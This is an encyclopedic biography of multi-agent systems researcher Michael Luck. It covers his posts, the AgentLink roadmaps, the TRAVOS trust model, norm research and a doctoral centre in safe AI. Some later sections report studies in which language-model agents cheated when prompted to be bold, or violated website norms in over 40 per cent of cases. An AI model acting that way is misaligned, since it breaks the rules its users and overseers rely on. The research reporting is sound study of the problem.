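# Michael Luck: multi-agent systems researcher and university leader

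## Education, early posts and roles in agent research

Michael Luck is a British computer scientist who studies software agents and has held senior posts in university management since 2013. He became Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost of the University of Sussex in September 2023 and was due to take the same title at the University of Bristol on 30 November 2026. At both universities, the provost is the senior academic officer. When Bristol announced his appointment, it credited him with more than 30 years' work on artificial intelligence (AI), over 300 papers and 12 books.

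A software agent is a program that pursues goals with some independence from its user. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, often with different owners, that interact to do what none could do alone. In *Agent Technology*, Luck, McBurney and colleagues (2005) describe a freight planning system that the Swiss firm Whitestein Technologies developed, originally for the delivery company DHL. Each agent represents one vehicle, and drivers send in their position and route. The agents of nearby vehicles then bid for a load in a kind of auction, which the vehicle that can deliver it most cheaply wins. The system looks for a good local arrangement rather than planning for all of Europe at once.

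### Posts and early research

Most of the dates in this table come from his King's College London staff profile, *Professor Michael Luck*. The Sussex dates come from vice-chancellor Sasha Roseneil's email to staff in the University of Sussex's *Professor Michael Luck leaving Sussex at the end of November* (2026).

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2000 | Lecturer, Department of Computer Science | University of Warwick |
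| 2000–2006 | Academic post, later professor, School of Electronics and Computer Science | University of Southampton |
| 2006 or 2007–2023 | Professor of Computer Science | King's College London |
| 2011–2013 | Head of the Department of Informatics | King's College London |
| 2013–2020 | Executive Dean, Faculty of Natural and Mathematical Sciences | King's College London |
| 2019–2022 | Director, UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI | King's College London |
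| 2022–2023 | Director, Institute for Artificial Intelligence | King's College London |
| September 2023–November 2026 | Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost | University of Sussex |
| From 30 November 2026, as announced | Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost | University of Bristol |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that funds most UK research grants. A Centre for Doctoral Training is a programme that trains PhD students in yearly cohorts on one theme.

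Two of the dates are uncertain. Some biographies say he moved to King's in 2007, but Bristol says he spent 17 years at King's before leaving for Sussex in 2023, which suggests he arrived in 2006. The difference may just be rounding, since January 2007 to September 2023 is sixteen years and eight months. King's says his time at the doctoral centre ended in 2022, but the University of Sussex's *Sussex appoints new Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost* (February 2023) still describes him as its director.

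Luck studied computer science at University College London and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and took his PhD at University College London in 1993. His early research concerned inductive discovery, the inference of general laws from particular observations. *Motivations in Inductive Discovery* (Luck, 1992) linked that subject to motivation, meaning the reasoner's goals in an investigation, which determine what facts are worth finding.

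He continued to study motivation when he turned to agents. At Warwick he began a long collaboration with Mark d'Inverno of the University of Westminster. His publication list at King's College London includes their joint papers on cooperation between "motivated" agents (1996) and on how motivation leads an agent to adopt a goal (1998). A motivation here is a standing drive from which an agent derives its goals and by which it ranks them. It gives a program a basis for accepting or refusing another program's request. At Warwick he also wrote with M. S. Joy about marking students' programs electronically and, in 1999, about plagiarism in programming assignments.

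By the end of the 1990s, agent research had grown so fast that researchers did not agree on what an agent was. Luck gave particular attention to this problem in *From definition to deployment*, a review he wrote at Warwick in 1999. He also discussed the technologies that had made the growth possible and the directions it might take.

He moved to Southampton in 2000, probably below the rank of professor. *Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and Preist, 2003) gives his title as "Dr" in January 2003, and the University of Southampton's *Roadmap on agent-based computing to be launched* (2005) gives it as "Professor", so he was most likely promoted between those dates. At Southampton he also worked on TRAVOS, a probabilistic model of trust and reputation among agents, and on norms, the rules for what agents must, may or must not do.

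### AgentLink and its forecasts

Much of his work for the wider field in those years was on AgentLink, the European Commission's network for research on agent-based computing. The Commission had supported the agent community through such projects since 1998. Luck directed AgentLink II, which began in August 2000, according to the University of Southampton's *AgentLink III*. He then sat on the executive committee of AgentLink III, which ran through 2004 and 2005. Its budget was one million euros, according to CORDIS's *EU funded project launches technology roadmap for agent-based computing*.

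Under Luck, AgentLink II spent its money on coordination. It ran a website, a magazine, annual summer schools and databases of agent software and projects, and gave free membership to European universities and companies interested in the subject. By 2005 the network had 192 member organisations, about 40 per cent of them from industry or research institutes. Its stated purposes included raising commercial awareness of agents and giving European industry an advantage. The two roadmaps it published, both with Luck as lead author, therefore had to advertise the technology as well as assess it.

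In the 2003 roadmap, Luck and colleagues set out four phases. In the first (2000–2002), one team designed all the agents in a system for one company, and the agents shared the same broad goals. In the second (2003–2005), systems would cross company boundaries, though one team would still design every participant. From 2006 to 2008, any agent that met published standards would be able to join, within one field such as electronic commerce. From about 2009, there would be "truly open" systems spanning many fields, whose agents would learn the local rules on arrival and work out shared languages by using them. They called these predictions bold and said the dates referred to the start of development, not to full take-up.

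In the 2005 roadmap, Luck and his colleagues kept the four phases but replaced the years with two kinds of numbers. The first came from a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's averages and then revise. The 23 panellists, 18 of them from industry, also saw one another's reasons. On average, they expected limited deployment in general applications by 2006, revenue to cover research and development costs by 2009, and mainstream deployment in 2010. Luck and his colleagues thought the 2010 date was optimistic given the panel's other answers, and that it made sense only for limited domains.

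The second kind was an adoption curve. Luck and colleagues based it on the history of object-oriented programming, an established way of organising software into reusable parts, which they assumed 75 per cent of organisations that develop software would eventually use. For agents, they assumed the same growth rate, a later start (1985 instead of 1962) and a lower ceiling of 35 per cent, because agents suit fewer applications. Under these assumptions, adoption reached 12 per cent by 2010 and grew fastest in mid-2014. They noted that the curve agreed with the survey, but this is weak support because both relied on the judgement of people close to the field.

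Adoption of agents faced three obstacles: research was young, developers lacked proven tools, and many of the best uses needed several companies to adopt agents together. To explore the last obstacle, AgentLink built a computer model in which simulated firms influenced one another's decisions, and ran it a thousand times for each of five industry structures. In an industry with deep, independent supply chains, full adoption took on average 76.5 rounds with no technical standard, 26.6 with one standard and 49.1 with two competing standards. Adoption was fastest with one standard and slowest with none in all five structures. AgentLink had not calibrated the model against market data and warned readers against basing policy on it.

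The 2010 date forecast for mainstream use looks wrong, at least for anything that people called an agent. In September 2008 the Financial Times still described agent-based development as "a novel way of writing software", in an article on King's College London's press list for Luck. The 12 per cent forecast is close to untestable. Luck and colleagues allowed that reputation systems and automated auction bidding might use agent techniques under other names, and one of their panellists expected that successful products would not look as though they contained agents.

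By 2026 agents are mainstream under their own name. Companies use agents built on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, to write software, search the web and operate other programs, sometimes in large teams. Such an agent can read the instructions for a service it has not used before and exchange messages with another agent in plain English. This is close to the behaviour that the 2003 roadmap expected in its fourth phase, from 2009 onward, but it arrived well over a decade late. Both roadmaps expected progress to come through standard message languages for agents, specialised design methods and formal vocabularies, and they tied the field's prospects to the Semantic Web (web pages with machine-readable meaning) and the Grid (shared computing power across institutions). Language-model agents developed largely without any of these. They are also not always used in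 open systems. Many of the agent teams that companies run in 2026 have one owner and one set of goals, which places them in the roadmap's first phase.

The warnings that Luck and his colleagues gave about agents have held up better than the dates they predicted. In 2003 they wrote that people would delegate work to an agent only if it served them at least as well as they could serve themselves, resisted tampering and kept details such as bank accounts private. In 2005 they listed balancing adaptability with predictability as a major unsolved challenge, and expected open systems to show good and bad properties that their designers had not imagined. Developers of language-model agents face the same problems.

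In a notice from the University of Southampton about the interim version of the roadmap, Luck gave one of its goals as "to predict the future of agent technologies". The 2005 roadmap, however, states that it is "not intended as a prediction of the future" and describes only one possible path.

### Commercial applications, field roles and company advice

AgentLink also collected cases of agents already at work. In one, three insurers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany had to settle claims for cross-border car accidents, but they kept their records in incompatible systems and exchanged information by phone, fax and email. The Dutch firm Acklin gave each insurer an agent that guarded its data and released specified items only to agents with permission. According to the 2005 roadmap, the time needed to identify a client and claim fell from six months to two minutes, most of it email delay,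 and one insurer's workload fell by the equivalent of three people. According to the 2003 roadmap, agent-based simulations of cargo routing at Southwest Airlines cut repeated handling of freight by 75 per cent and raised revenue by 10 million dollars. AgentLink was a promotional network that chose to publish these successes, so they do not show how often such projects failed.

*Commercial Applications of Agents* (Belecheanu, Munroe and colleagues, 2006) drew on the same programme. Roxana Belecheanu was the lead author, and Luck was one of the seven authors. The paper compares successful deployments across a range of industries and draws lessons on bringing agent technology to market. Its authors presented it in May 2006 at AAMAS, the field's main international conference, in Hakodate, Japan. It won the award there for best industrial and applied paper from DARPA, the American defence research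 agency, according to KMi (2006), the Open University institute that Belecheanu had joined. Two months earlier Luck had produced a booklet for general readers, *50 Facts about Agent-Based Computing*, with examples ranging from household appliances to transport, according to the University of Southampton's *Little book addresses some of our biggest systems*.

Luck co-founded the UK Multi-Agent Systems workshops and chaired their steering committee. According to d'Inverno and Luck in *Multi-agent systems research into the 21st century*, the December 2000 workshop in Oxford was the fifth in five years and drew over 80 participants. He also co-founded the European workshop series, EUMAS, which began in 2003, and was the first chair of its steering committee. He was a director of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems from 2008 to 2014, and general co-chair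 of the AAMAS conference in Toronto in May 2010. From 2016 to 2022 he co-edited the field's leading journal, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence elected him a fellow in 2020.

He has advised two companies in fields close to his research. He is scientific adviser to the board of Aerogility, which sells agent-based scheduling and forecasting software, mainly to the aerospace industry. In 2008 and 2009 he co-wrote papers on a related subject, electronic contracts for aircraft aftercare (the maintenance and support of aircraft in service). In January 2019 he joined the AI advisory board of ContactEngine, which uses conversational AI to handle companies' dealings with their customers.

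## Research on agents, trust and norms

### The SMART framework

Luck developed his most general account of what an agent is with Mark d'Inverno, with whom he had shared an office as a PhD student. *Understanding Agent Systems* (d'Inverno and Luck, 2001) sets out a framework called SMART, which has four levels. An entity is anything with attributes, which are features an observer could perceive, such as position or colour. An entity that can also act on its surroundings is an object. An object that serves a goal is an agent, and an agent with its own motivations is an autonomous agent. For example, an idle welding robot is an object. It becomes an agent when an engineer sets it to weld a car door. To be autonomous, it would need motivations from which it could generate its own goals.

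They wrote the definitions in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. They defined a state of the environment as a set of attributes, an action as a function from one state to another, and a goal as a set of attributes to bring about.

SMART ties autonomy to motivation because goals can pass from one entity to another. A user gives a program a goal, and the program may hand part of it to a second program. The chain has to start somewhere, and in SMART it starts with an entity that generates goals instead of receiving them. Autonomy in this sense is all or nothing. A program that got all its goals from its user would not be autonomous, even if it worked unsupervised for days.

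The definitions have drawbacks. Any tool in use counts as an agent, so the word excludes little. A designer normally supplies a program's motivations, so even an autonomous agent's goals originate with someone else. In the second edition, d'Inverno and Luck (2003) added three chapters. One used ideas from discovery, the subject of Luck's early research, to analyse how autonomous agents interact.

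An autonomous agent can refuse a request, or agree to it and then fail to carry it out. Other agents therefore need a way to predict or influence what it does, and Luck worked on both problems.

### How TRAVOS estimates trust

In *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005) describe TRAVOS (Trust and Reputation model for Agent-based Virtual OrganisationS), a model for predicting how other agents will behave. They designed it for the Grid, where agents from different organisations would form temporary alliances. An agent would often deal with strangers, and the agents it asked about them might gain by lying.

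Trust in TRAVOS is one agent's estimate of the probability that another will do what it agreed to do. The model assumes that this probability is fixed but unknown. At the start, the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then counts the agreements that the other agent has kept (m) and broken (n), and sets two parameters:

α = m + 1 and β = n + 1

The parameters α and β define a beta distribution, a curve whose height at each probability b is proportional to b^(α−1) × (1−b)^(β−1). Trust is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β). Confidence is the share of the area under the curve within a chosen margin, ε, of the mean.

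If an agent has kept four agreements and broken three, then α = 5, β = 4 and trust is 5/9, or 0.56. With ε = 0.1, confidence is about 0.45, which Teacy and his colleagues give as 0.4. With 40 agreements kept and 30 broken, trust would be almost the same, at 0.57, but confidence would exceed 0.9.

When confidence is below a set threshold, the agent asks others for their records and adds them to its own. Suppose one agent reports 12 kept and 9 broken, and another reports 1 kept and 4 broken. The totals are then 17 kept and 16 broken, so α = 18 and β = 17. Trust falls to 0.51 and confidence rises to about 0.76.

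These numbers come from a figure in the 2005 paper that does not quite follow the paper's equations. The figure reverses the first record to 3 kept and 4 broken when pooling the three records. It also adds the α and β values instead of the underlying counts, so it includes the initial 1s three times. The figure therefore has 19 and 20 where the equations give 17 and 18, though the mean is 0.49 either way.

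Simple addition is easy to exploit, because a source can dominate the total by claiming a huge number of dealings. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, existing evidence with α = 540 and β = 280 gives a trust value of 0.66. A further report with both parameters at 200 lowers it to 0.61, but one with both at 5,000 lowers it to 0.51. TRAVOS therefore discounts each report before adding it:

1. The agent divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, for instance five of equal width, and finds the one that contains the mean of the new report.
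2. It looks up the earlier occasions on which the same source gave it a report in that interval, and counts how many of its own subsequent dealings succeeded and how many failed.
3. It forms a beta distribution from these counts. The share of this distribution inside the interval is the source's accuracy, ρ.
4. It moves the report's mean, E, and standard deviation, σ, towards those of a flat distribution, which represents no information. The new mean is 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5), and the new standard deviation is 0.29 + ρ(σ − 0.29).
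5. It converts the results back into numbers of kept and broken agreements, and adds these to its totals.

At ρ = 0.5, the report of 12 kept and 9 broken shrinks to about 2.0 and 1.6. Inflated claims shrink far more. A report of 4,999 kept and 4,999 broken counts as about 4 of each at ρ = 0.5, and 111 of each even at ρ = 0.9. New sources start with little influence because ρ is 0.2 when there are five intervals and no history.

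### Simulations of TRAVOS

Teacy and his colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose probabilities of keeping an agreement ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer estimated these probabilities with the help of 20 sources. Accurate sources passed on their records unchanged, and noisy sources added random error. Lying sources reversed the mean, so that a provider with a record of 0.9 appeared as 0.1. The researchers measured the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities over 50 runs.

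The experiment had two baselines. One was a consumer that always guessed 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.25. The other was the Beta Reputation System (BRS), which uses the same kind of distribution but ignores reports far from the average.

In populations with liars, TRAVOS never had a larger error than BRS. Its error fell as the consumer gained experience of the sources, while that of BRS stayed flat because BRS does not learn. Both models did better than the constant guess when half the sources lied but worse when all of them did, though TRAVOS had the smaller error in that case. BRS had a small advantage in one case, when every source was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) suggest in *TRAVOS* that ignoring outliers worked well there because the noise averaged out to zero.

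Reports from others could also do harm. When half the sources lied and there were only ten past dealings with each, a consumer that combined reports with its own experience did worse for a time than one that used its experience alone. The effect disappeared with 20 dealings.

The simulated populations favoured TRAVOS. BRS assumes that most sources are accurate, but either half or all of the sources lied, and a market with a small dishonest minority would have been a fairer test. The simulated liars also lied every time, which makes them easy to detect. A source that told the truth until it had a good record, then lied only when it had much to gain, would be harder to detect.

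### Assumptions and a rival model

The simulated providers were built to meet three of the model's assumptions, so the experiments could not test them. One is that a provider's behaviour stays the same over time. If a provider keeps 50 agreements and then breaks ten in a row, its trust value is still 0.82. The agent's confidence in that value is above 0.9, so it may not ask other agents. Teacy and his colleagues called this assumption unsafe in many cases and planned to give less weight to old experience.

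Another assumption is that every agreement is either kept or broken, so a delivery that is an hour late and one that never arrives can both count as failures. Luck and his co-authors conceded that some uses would need a more detailed measure. In the 2006 paper, they also limited each record to similar obligations, since an agent may be reliable at one service and poor at another.

The model also assumes that a provider treats all its partners alike. If it serves a valued customer well and neglects the rest, that customer's honest report will mislead others. TRAVOS partly corrects for this, because ρ measures how well a source's reports match the agent's own later experience, whatever the reason for a mismatch. But this works only if many providers discriminate in the same way, because if only one does, the source's record on the others won't show that its report on that one is misleading.

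Discounting also wastes information. A source that always reverses the truth would be very useful to an agent that knew this, but an agent using TRAVOS learns only to ignore it. Haghpanah and desJardins's *PRep* model (2012) instead corrects biased reports. It compares a source's report on one agent with direct experience of that agent, estimates how optimistic or pessimistic the source is, and adjusts the source's later reports on other agents. Suppose a source presents 30 per cent of broken agreements as kept, and reports 65 kept out of 100. The best estimate of the true number is 50, because 50 plus 30 per cent of the other 50 makes 65.

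They tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. A player had ten rounds with its opponent and reports from ten sources, drawn from a population in which 41 per cent were unbiased. It had to estimate the opponent's competence, meaning how reliably the opponent carried out its intended action. Over 100 runs, TRAVOS had an average error of 0.078 and PRep 0.043. Total payoff rose from 2,085 to 2,264, or about 9 per cent. The difference in error disappeared once the player had 30 rounds of direct experience.

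The set-up suited PRep because each source had a constant bias in one direction, the pattern PRep is designed to detect. But Haghpanah and desJardins gave TRAVOS the opponent's true willingness to honour commitments, which PRep had to estimate. PRep also cannot recognise an optimistic source from a report on an agent that never defaults, since there are no failures to hide. The result is good evidence that correcting biased reports works better than discounting them when the bias is steady and direct experience is scarce.

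### Trust among language-model agents

In 2026, researchers adapted these methods for agents built on large language models. *Σ-Mem* (2026), a paper on reliability records for such agents, lists TRAVOS among its forerunners and notes that trust models like it mostly relied on predefined categories of interaction. This limits their use for language-model agents, whose tasks vary widely.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the system closest in structure to the one by Teacy and his colleagues. Each agent rates its peers with beta distributions and checks the credibility of second-hand reports before using them. It can also reduce the weight of old evidence, which Teacy and his colleagues had planned to do.

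*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes another form of decay, in which trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. An agent with a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after 30 days of inactivity. The system keeps a separate score for each subject, so an agent with a good record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine. Because the decay depends on elapsed time, it gives little protection against an agent that suddenly becomes unreliable.

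The negotiation experiments in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) avoid second-hand reports by giving every agent the full public transcript. A language model counts the good and bad events in the transcript, and ordinary code uses a version of BRS to turn the counts into a trust score. Each agent keeps its own evidence, so no source can lie to it about a third party. This approach would not work in the open markets that TRAVOS was meant for, where most dealings are private.

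Language models can also judge reliability without a formula. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models used a history of interactions to pick the most reliable of four peers, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, most models were right more than 90 per cent of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85 per cent, while two small Qwen models scored 40 to 52.5 per cent. A formula still has the advantage that people can check how it reached a score.

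### Norms and the decision to comply

Norms can influence agents that might otherwise default on their obligations. In *Constraining autonomy through norms* (2002), Luck, d'Inverno and López y López let an agent's motivations determine whether it complies with a norm, rather than building agents that always obey. They ran simulations of the effects on individual agents and on whole societies.

Fabiola López y López developed the idea in a PhD thesis that Luck supervised. In *Social Power and Norms*, López y López (2003) names the possible strategies. A "social" agent complies with norms as a matter of course and a "rebellious" one rejects them. A "fearful" agent responds to punishments and a "greedy" one to rewards. "Pressured" and "opportunistic" agents respond only if the punishment or reward would affect goals that matter to them. Other agents imitate their neighbours or return favours.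 The experiments compared societies of a single type with mixtures, such as social and rebellious agents together.

In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004) define a norm as having addressees who must comply, goals they must satisfy, a context in which it applies, and possibly exceptions, beneficiaries, punishments and rewards. They say an agent might break a norm on purpose because it conflicts with the agent's goals, because it conflicts with another norm, or because the agent belongs to several societies with different rules.

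They apply the same reasoning to joining a society. Suppose an agent wants information from a private database, whose owners require it to respect confidentiality and copyright. The agent works out which of its goals membership would help and which goals its new duties would hinder. It joins if the goals that benefit are at least as important as those that suffer. After joining, its motivations may still lead it to drop a norm. It also cannot always leave once it has what it wanted. For example, an agent that borrows from a credit bureau must stay until it has repaid the loan. An agent may also stay to return a favour, to help an ally or because another member coerces it.

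The weak point is that López y López and colleagues assume a function that rates the importance of any set of goals, given the agent's motivations, but do not explain how to calculate it. Their condition for joining also leaves out how likely other members are to do what they agreed to do, which TRAVOS estimates.

Many agents of the period chose their actions from a library of ready-made plans. In *Norm-based behaviour modification in BDI agents* (2009), Felipe Meneguzzi and Luck let an agent change this library while it was running, so that it could comply with the norms it accepted. The agent created plans to fulfil obligations and suppressed plans that would violate prohibitions.

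Luck and his co-authors later addressed some difficulties with this approach. Vasconcelos, Oren and colleagues (2011) considered how an agent should act on its plans when norms contradict one another. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) argued that designs that restrict an agent's choice of plans interfere with its reasoning and limit its autonomy more than the norms require. For instance, an agent that suppresses a whole plan because one step is forbidden may be unable to use that plan even when the norm does not apply.

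### Norms that agents enforce themselves

An agent usually loses something by punishing another, so each would prefer to leave the job to others. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy called the metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. Axelrod's simulated agents differed in boldness (their readiness to break a norm) and vengefulness (their readiness to punish). *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) notes an alternative, indirect reciprocity, which does not require agents to accept the short-term loss from punishing.

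Samhar Mahmoud, Luck and others examined Axelrod's model in a series of papers beginning in 2010. In *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015), they ran the model for much longer than usual and found that norms could collapse after they had seemed secure. They also rejected two of the model's assumptions: that agents know of every violation, and that they can copy the private strategies of more successful agents. In their version, agents learn from their own results, and punish another agent for ignoring a violation only if they saw the violation themselves. These changes make the model more plausible for online networks and electronic markets. According to King's College London's publication list, other papers in the series studied networks with highly connected hubs and agents with limited resources.

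Researchers have since repeated Axelrod's experiment with language models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Horiguchi and colleagues found in 2024 that such agents could form metanorms through conversation alone. But *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that when the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs and punished those who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues explained that the other agents saw such punishment as a disruption of order.

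These experiments may not predict how language-model agents will behave in practice. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the results follow largely from the payoffs the experimenters chose, and that human-like punishment is unsurprising in models trained on human data. Outside the laboratory, an agent's instructions and training determine what it treats as important, and there may be no explicit payoffs to use in predicting which norms will emerge.

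Enforcement also depends on noticing violations. The survey describes a 2024 test in which language-model agents on websites showed awareness of norms less than 10 per cent of the time and violated them in over 40 per cent of cases. The same models did much better when they were not acting as agents. Newer models may do better.

Whether to let agents break rules is still an open design question. Thirty-six researchers discussed it at a 2025 seminar on systems that combine people and AI agents. In the seminar report, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues (2025) ask how to tell when breaking a rule is legitimate, whether an agent should be able to negotiate its sanction, and which rules to build into the technology so that they are hard to break.

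## Doctoral training in safe AI and his public views on AI risk

In 2019 Luck became the founding director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), which trains PhD students to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. King's College London leads the centre and runs it with Imperial College London. In *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), King's promised five yearly cohorts, starting that September, with about 65 students in all.

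The money came from UKRI's first round of AI training centres. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists 16 centres at 14 universities. UKRI contributed £100 million, outside partners £78 million and the universities £23 million, to train about 1,000 students over eight years. An equal split of UKRI's money would have given each centre £6.25 million, though the King's grant may have been different.

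The centre lists 11 students in its first cohort, and STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020) reports another 11. The intake rose to 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, according to STAI CDT's notices on its fourth (2022) and fifth (2023) cohorts. The centre's news pages name seven students from the 2021 cohort, so the five cohorts total at least 63 students, close to the target.

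Luck's deputy was Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial, who works on mathematical proofs about AI systems. STAI CDT's *People* lists an independent advisory board, with members from the US Naval Research Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's business department.

### Training and a student project

Students take courses during their four-year PhD. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* includes technical methods, the philosophy and ethics of AI, and responsible research. Students also learn how their work relates to legislation and regulation. Companies set problems for a group project and a hackathon, sponsor some of the research and offer internships. They have committed more than £1 million, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*.

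Mackenzie Jorgensen's thesis combined the technical and legal sides of this training. It concerned programs that sort people into groups, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse. Researchers have devised many ways to reduce bias in such programs, but it was unclear whether these protect the people they are meant to help. In experiments on financial decisions, Jorgensen found that common methods could, under certain conditions, prolong or worsen the harm to disadvantaged groups. For example, a lender might equalise approval rates by making loans that some borrowers cannot repay, which would leave them with worse credit records.

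Jorgensen proposed cost-sensitive learning instead, in which the program treats some mistakes as more serious than others. The thesis also classified methods by how much they make a program rely on demographic data, which could matter under British discrimination law (STAI CDT, 2025).

### What symbolic AI can guarantee

The centre's technical premise was that symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, logic or models, is easier to check than AI that learns from data. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) named driverless vehicles and image recognition as areas where systems might be unsafe because nobody could give assurance about their behaviour. Even accurate systems often gave users no reasons for their outputs, and sometimes the engineers who built the systems could not understand them.

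The centre calls a system safe when people have some assurance that it behaves correctly. In 2019 it called a system "trusted" if the average user could have confidence in it. Its later definition replaces "trusted" with "trustworthy" and requires that confidence to be "well-placed". This is an improvement, because people can be confident in a system that is wrong. It is also a stricter standard than that of TRAVOS, Luck's earlier trust model, which estimated an agent's reliability from past conduct, because a guarantee should hold before the system has any past conduct to judge.

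Symbolic methods can make a program's decisions easier to check and explain. Suppose a lending program refuses a loan if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income or if the applicant defaulted in the past year, and otherwise approves it. An engineer can prove that two applicants who differ only in age will get the same answer, since neither rule uses age. A refused applicant can learn which rule applied. The proof does not show that the rules are fair, or that the bank has recorded the applicant's income correctly.

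Rules of this kind need clean inputs. In *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, Silverman quotes Richard Evans, a DeepMind scientist and then also a PhD student at Imperial, on a blurred image that might be a 4 or a 7. Neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from examples, handle such images well, but it is hard to tell how they reach an answer.

Lomuscio's research group therefore tried to prove properties of neural networks themselves. Patrick Henriksen, one of the centre's first students, developed proofs that a network will perform well when something disturbs its input, such as a change in lighting or a failing sensor. Typically, the researcher specifies how much a given input may change and shows that no change within that range alters the network's answer. Henriksen also worked on training networks to resist disturbances and on repairing faults after training.

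Lomuscio told Silverman that the aim was "complete confidence" that safety-critical systems would perform correctly "in all scenarios". That was too ambitious, because a proof covers only the disturbances the researcher has specified, and someone must first define correct behaviour in mathematical terms. Such a definition is feasible for a system that reads road signs, but much harder for an agent that can browse the web, write programs and choose how to do a task.

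Elizabeth Black, who succeeded Luck as director, favours combining the two approaches. In *Reimagining AI Futures*, she argues that such hybrids could handle large problems while letting people verify the results. The students' projects also drew on both approaches. Sophia Kalanovska studied how logical rules could represent what a neural network does and so help explain it, while others tested language models that write code. Some research also examined the centre's own premise. In 2021, Nandi Schoots presented a paper on the safety of inductive logic programming, a symbolic method that learns rules from examples.

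### Succession, funding and graduates

Luck probably stepped down in 2023, as some biographies say, not in 2022, the date King's College London gives. When STAI CDT announced the change, it said he was leaving because he would join Sussex "later this year", which was 2023. Lomuscio stepped down at the same time.

UKRI did not fund the centre for a second round. Black led a bid for a successor in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), which is listed in UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023). But when UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres that autumn, King's was not among the lead universities or their partners. One of the 12 was a centre at York for the safety of autonomous systems, so UKRI was still interested in the subject.

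King's has since used the name STaR-AI for its own doctoral programme, which it describes as building on the earlier centre, with supervisors from law and digital humanities as well as informatics. The original centre still supports its existing students. Those who joined in October 2023 should finish in about 2027 if they take the planned four years.

Several of its students have gone on to work in AI safety. Henriksen, its first graduate, joined Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of Imperial, to continue his research on reliable machine learning, according to STAI CDT (2023). Jorgensen went to the Alan Turing Institute to study human oversight of AI.

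Richard Willis took a research post on a project with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The project examines what AI assistants do when their users' interests conflict with other people's. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis gives the example of an assistant that could book the earliest doctor's appointment or leave it for someone more seriously ill. He worries that competition will push developers to build assistants that always put their users first. The centre chose which careers to publicise, so these may not be typical.

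Luck also supervised work on trust outside the centre. In late 2020 he and Detlef Nauck, head of AI research at the telecommunications company BT, advertised a PhD on "games of trust and ethics" for the use of AI, according to King's College London (2020). The student would spend at least three months at BT.

### The King's Institute for AI

Luck's last post at King's College London was founding director of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he led until 2023. Some biographies date his directorship from 2021, but the university's *What is the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence?* says the institute launched in 2022. He may have begun preparing it the year before. The institute was meant to make the university's AI research more visible, connect researchers in different faculties and give outside partners a point of contact.

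The university held a public festival of AI from 24 to 28 May 2023. The institute's exhibition, "Bringing the Human to the Artificial", ran from 2 May to 30 June at Bush House in central London and included work by the centre's PhD students. It covered uses of AI from product marketing to medicine and security, and the question of what limits society should put on them. A separate exhibition, "AI: Who's Looking After Me?", ran at Science Gallery London from June 2023 to January 2024.

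### His views on AI, regulation and explanation

During the festival, King's published a conversation between Luck and Siddharth Khajuria, the gallery's director. In *Look beneath the hood of AI* (2023), Luck defined AI as machine behaviour that people would call intelligent in a person, a much looser definition than the formal ones he wrote for software agents. His main point was that AI is "a great big bag" of techniques for different problems, and that people wrongly see it as a single technology. He said recent progress had come in one particular set of applications, but with significant effects on society.

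Luck supported regulating AI but said it was hard to get right. He noted that Britain, the European Union and others were considering how to stop AI getting "out of control", but he did not endorse a particular law. He also wanted a wider range of people, including minority groups, to influence how AI develops, and asked who had no voice in the discussion.

Luck said that a lender that relies on an AI system's advice must be able to explain its decision, and that new regulation was making this a legal question as well as an ethical one. He mentioned court decisions as another example.

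Explanation can be difficult even when the method is simple. Seth Flaxman, a statistician at Imperial, gave Silverman the example of a program that plots past borrowers by age and income, then approves a new applicant if most of the nine nearest borrowers repaid their loans. A full explanation would breach those nine people's privacy by revealing their details, and the lender may no longer have the data. Jorgensen's findings also suggest that a lender could explain exactly how it had corrected for bias and still leave disadvantaged borrowers worse off. Luck's requirement is reasonable, but meeting it would not by itself make a decision fair.

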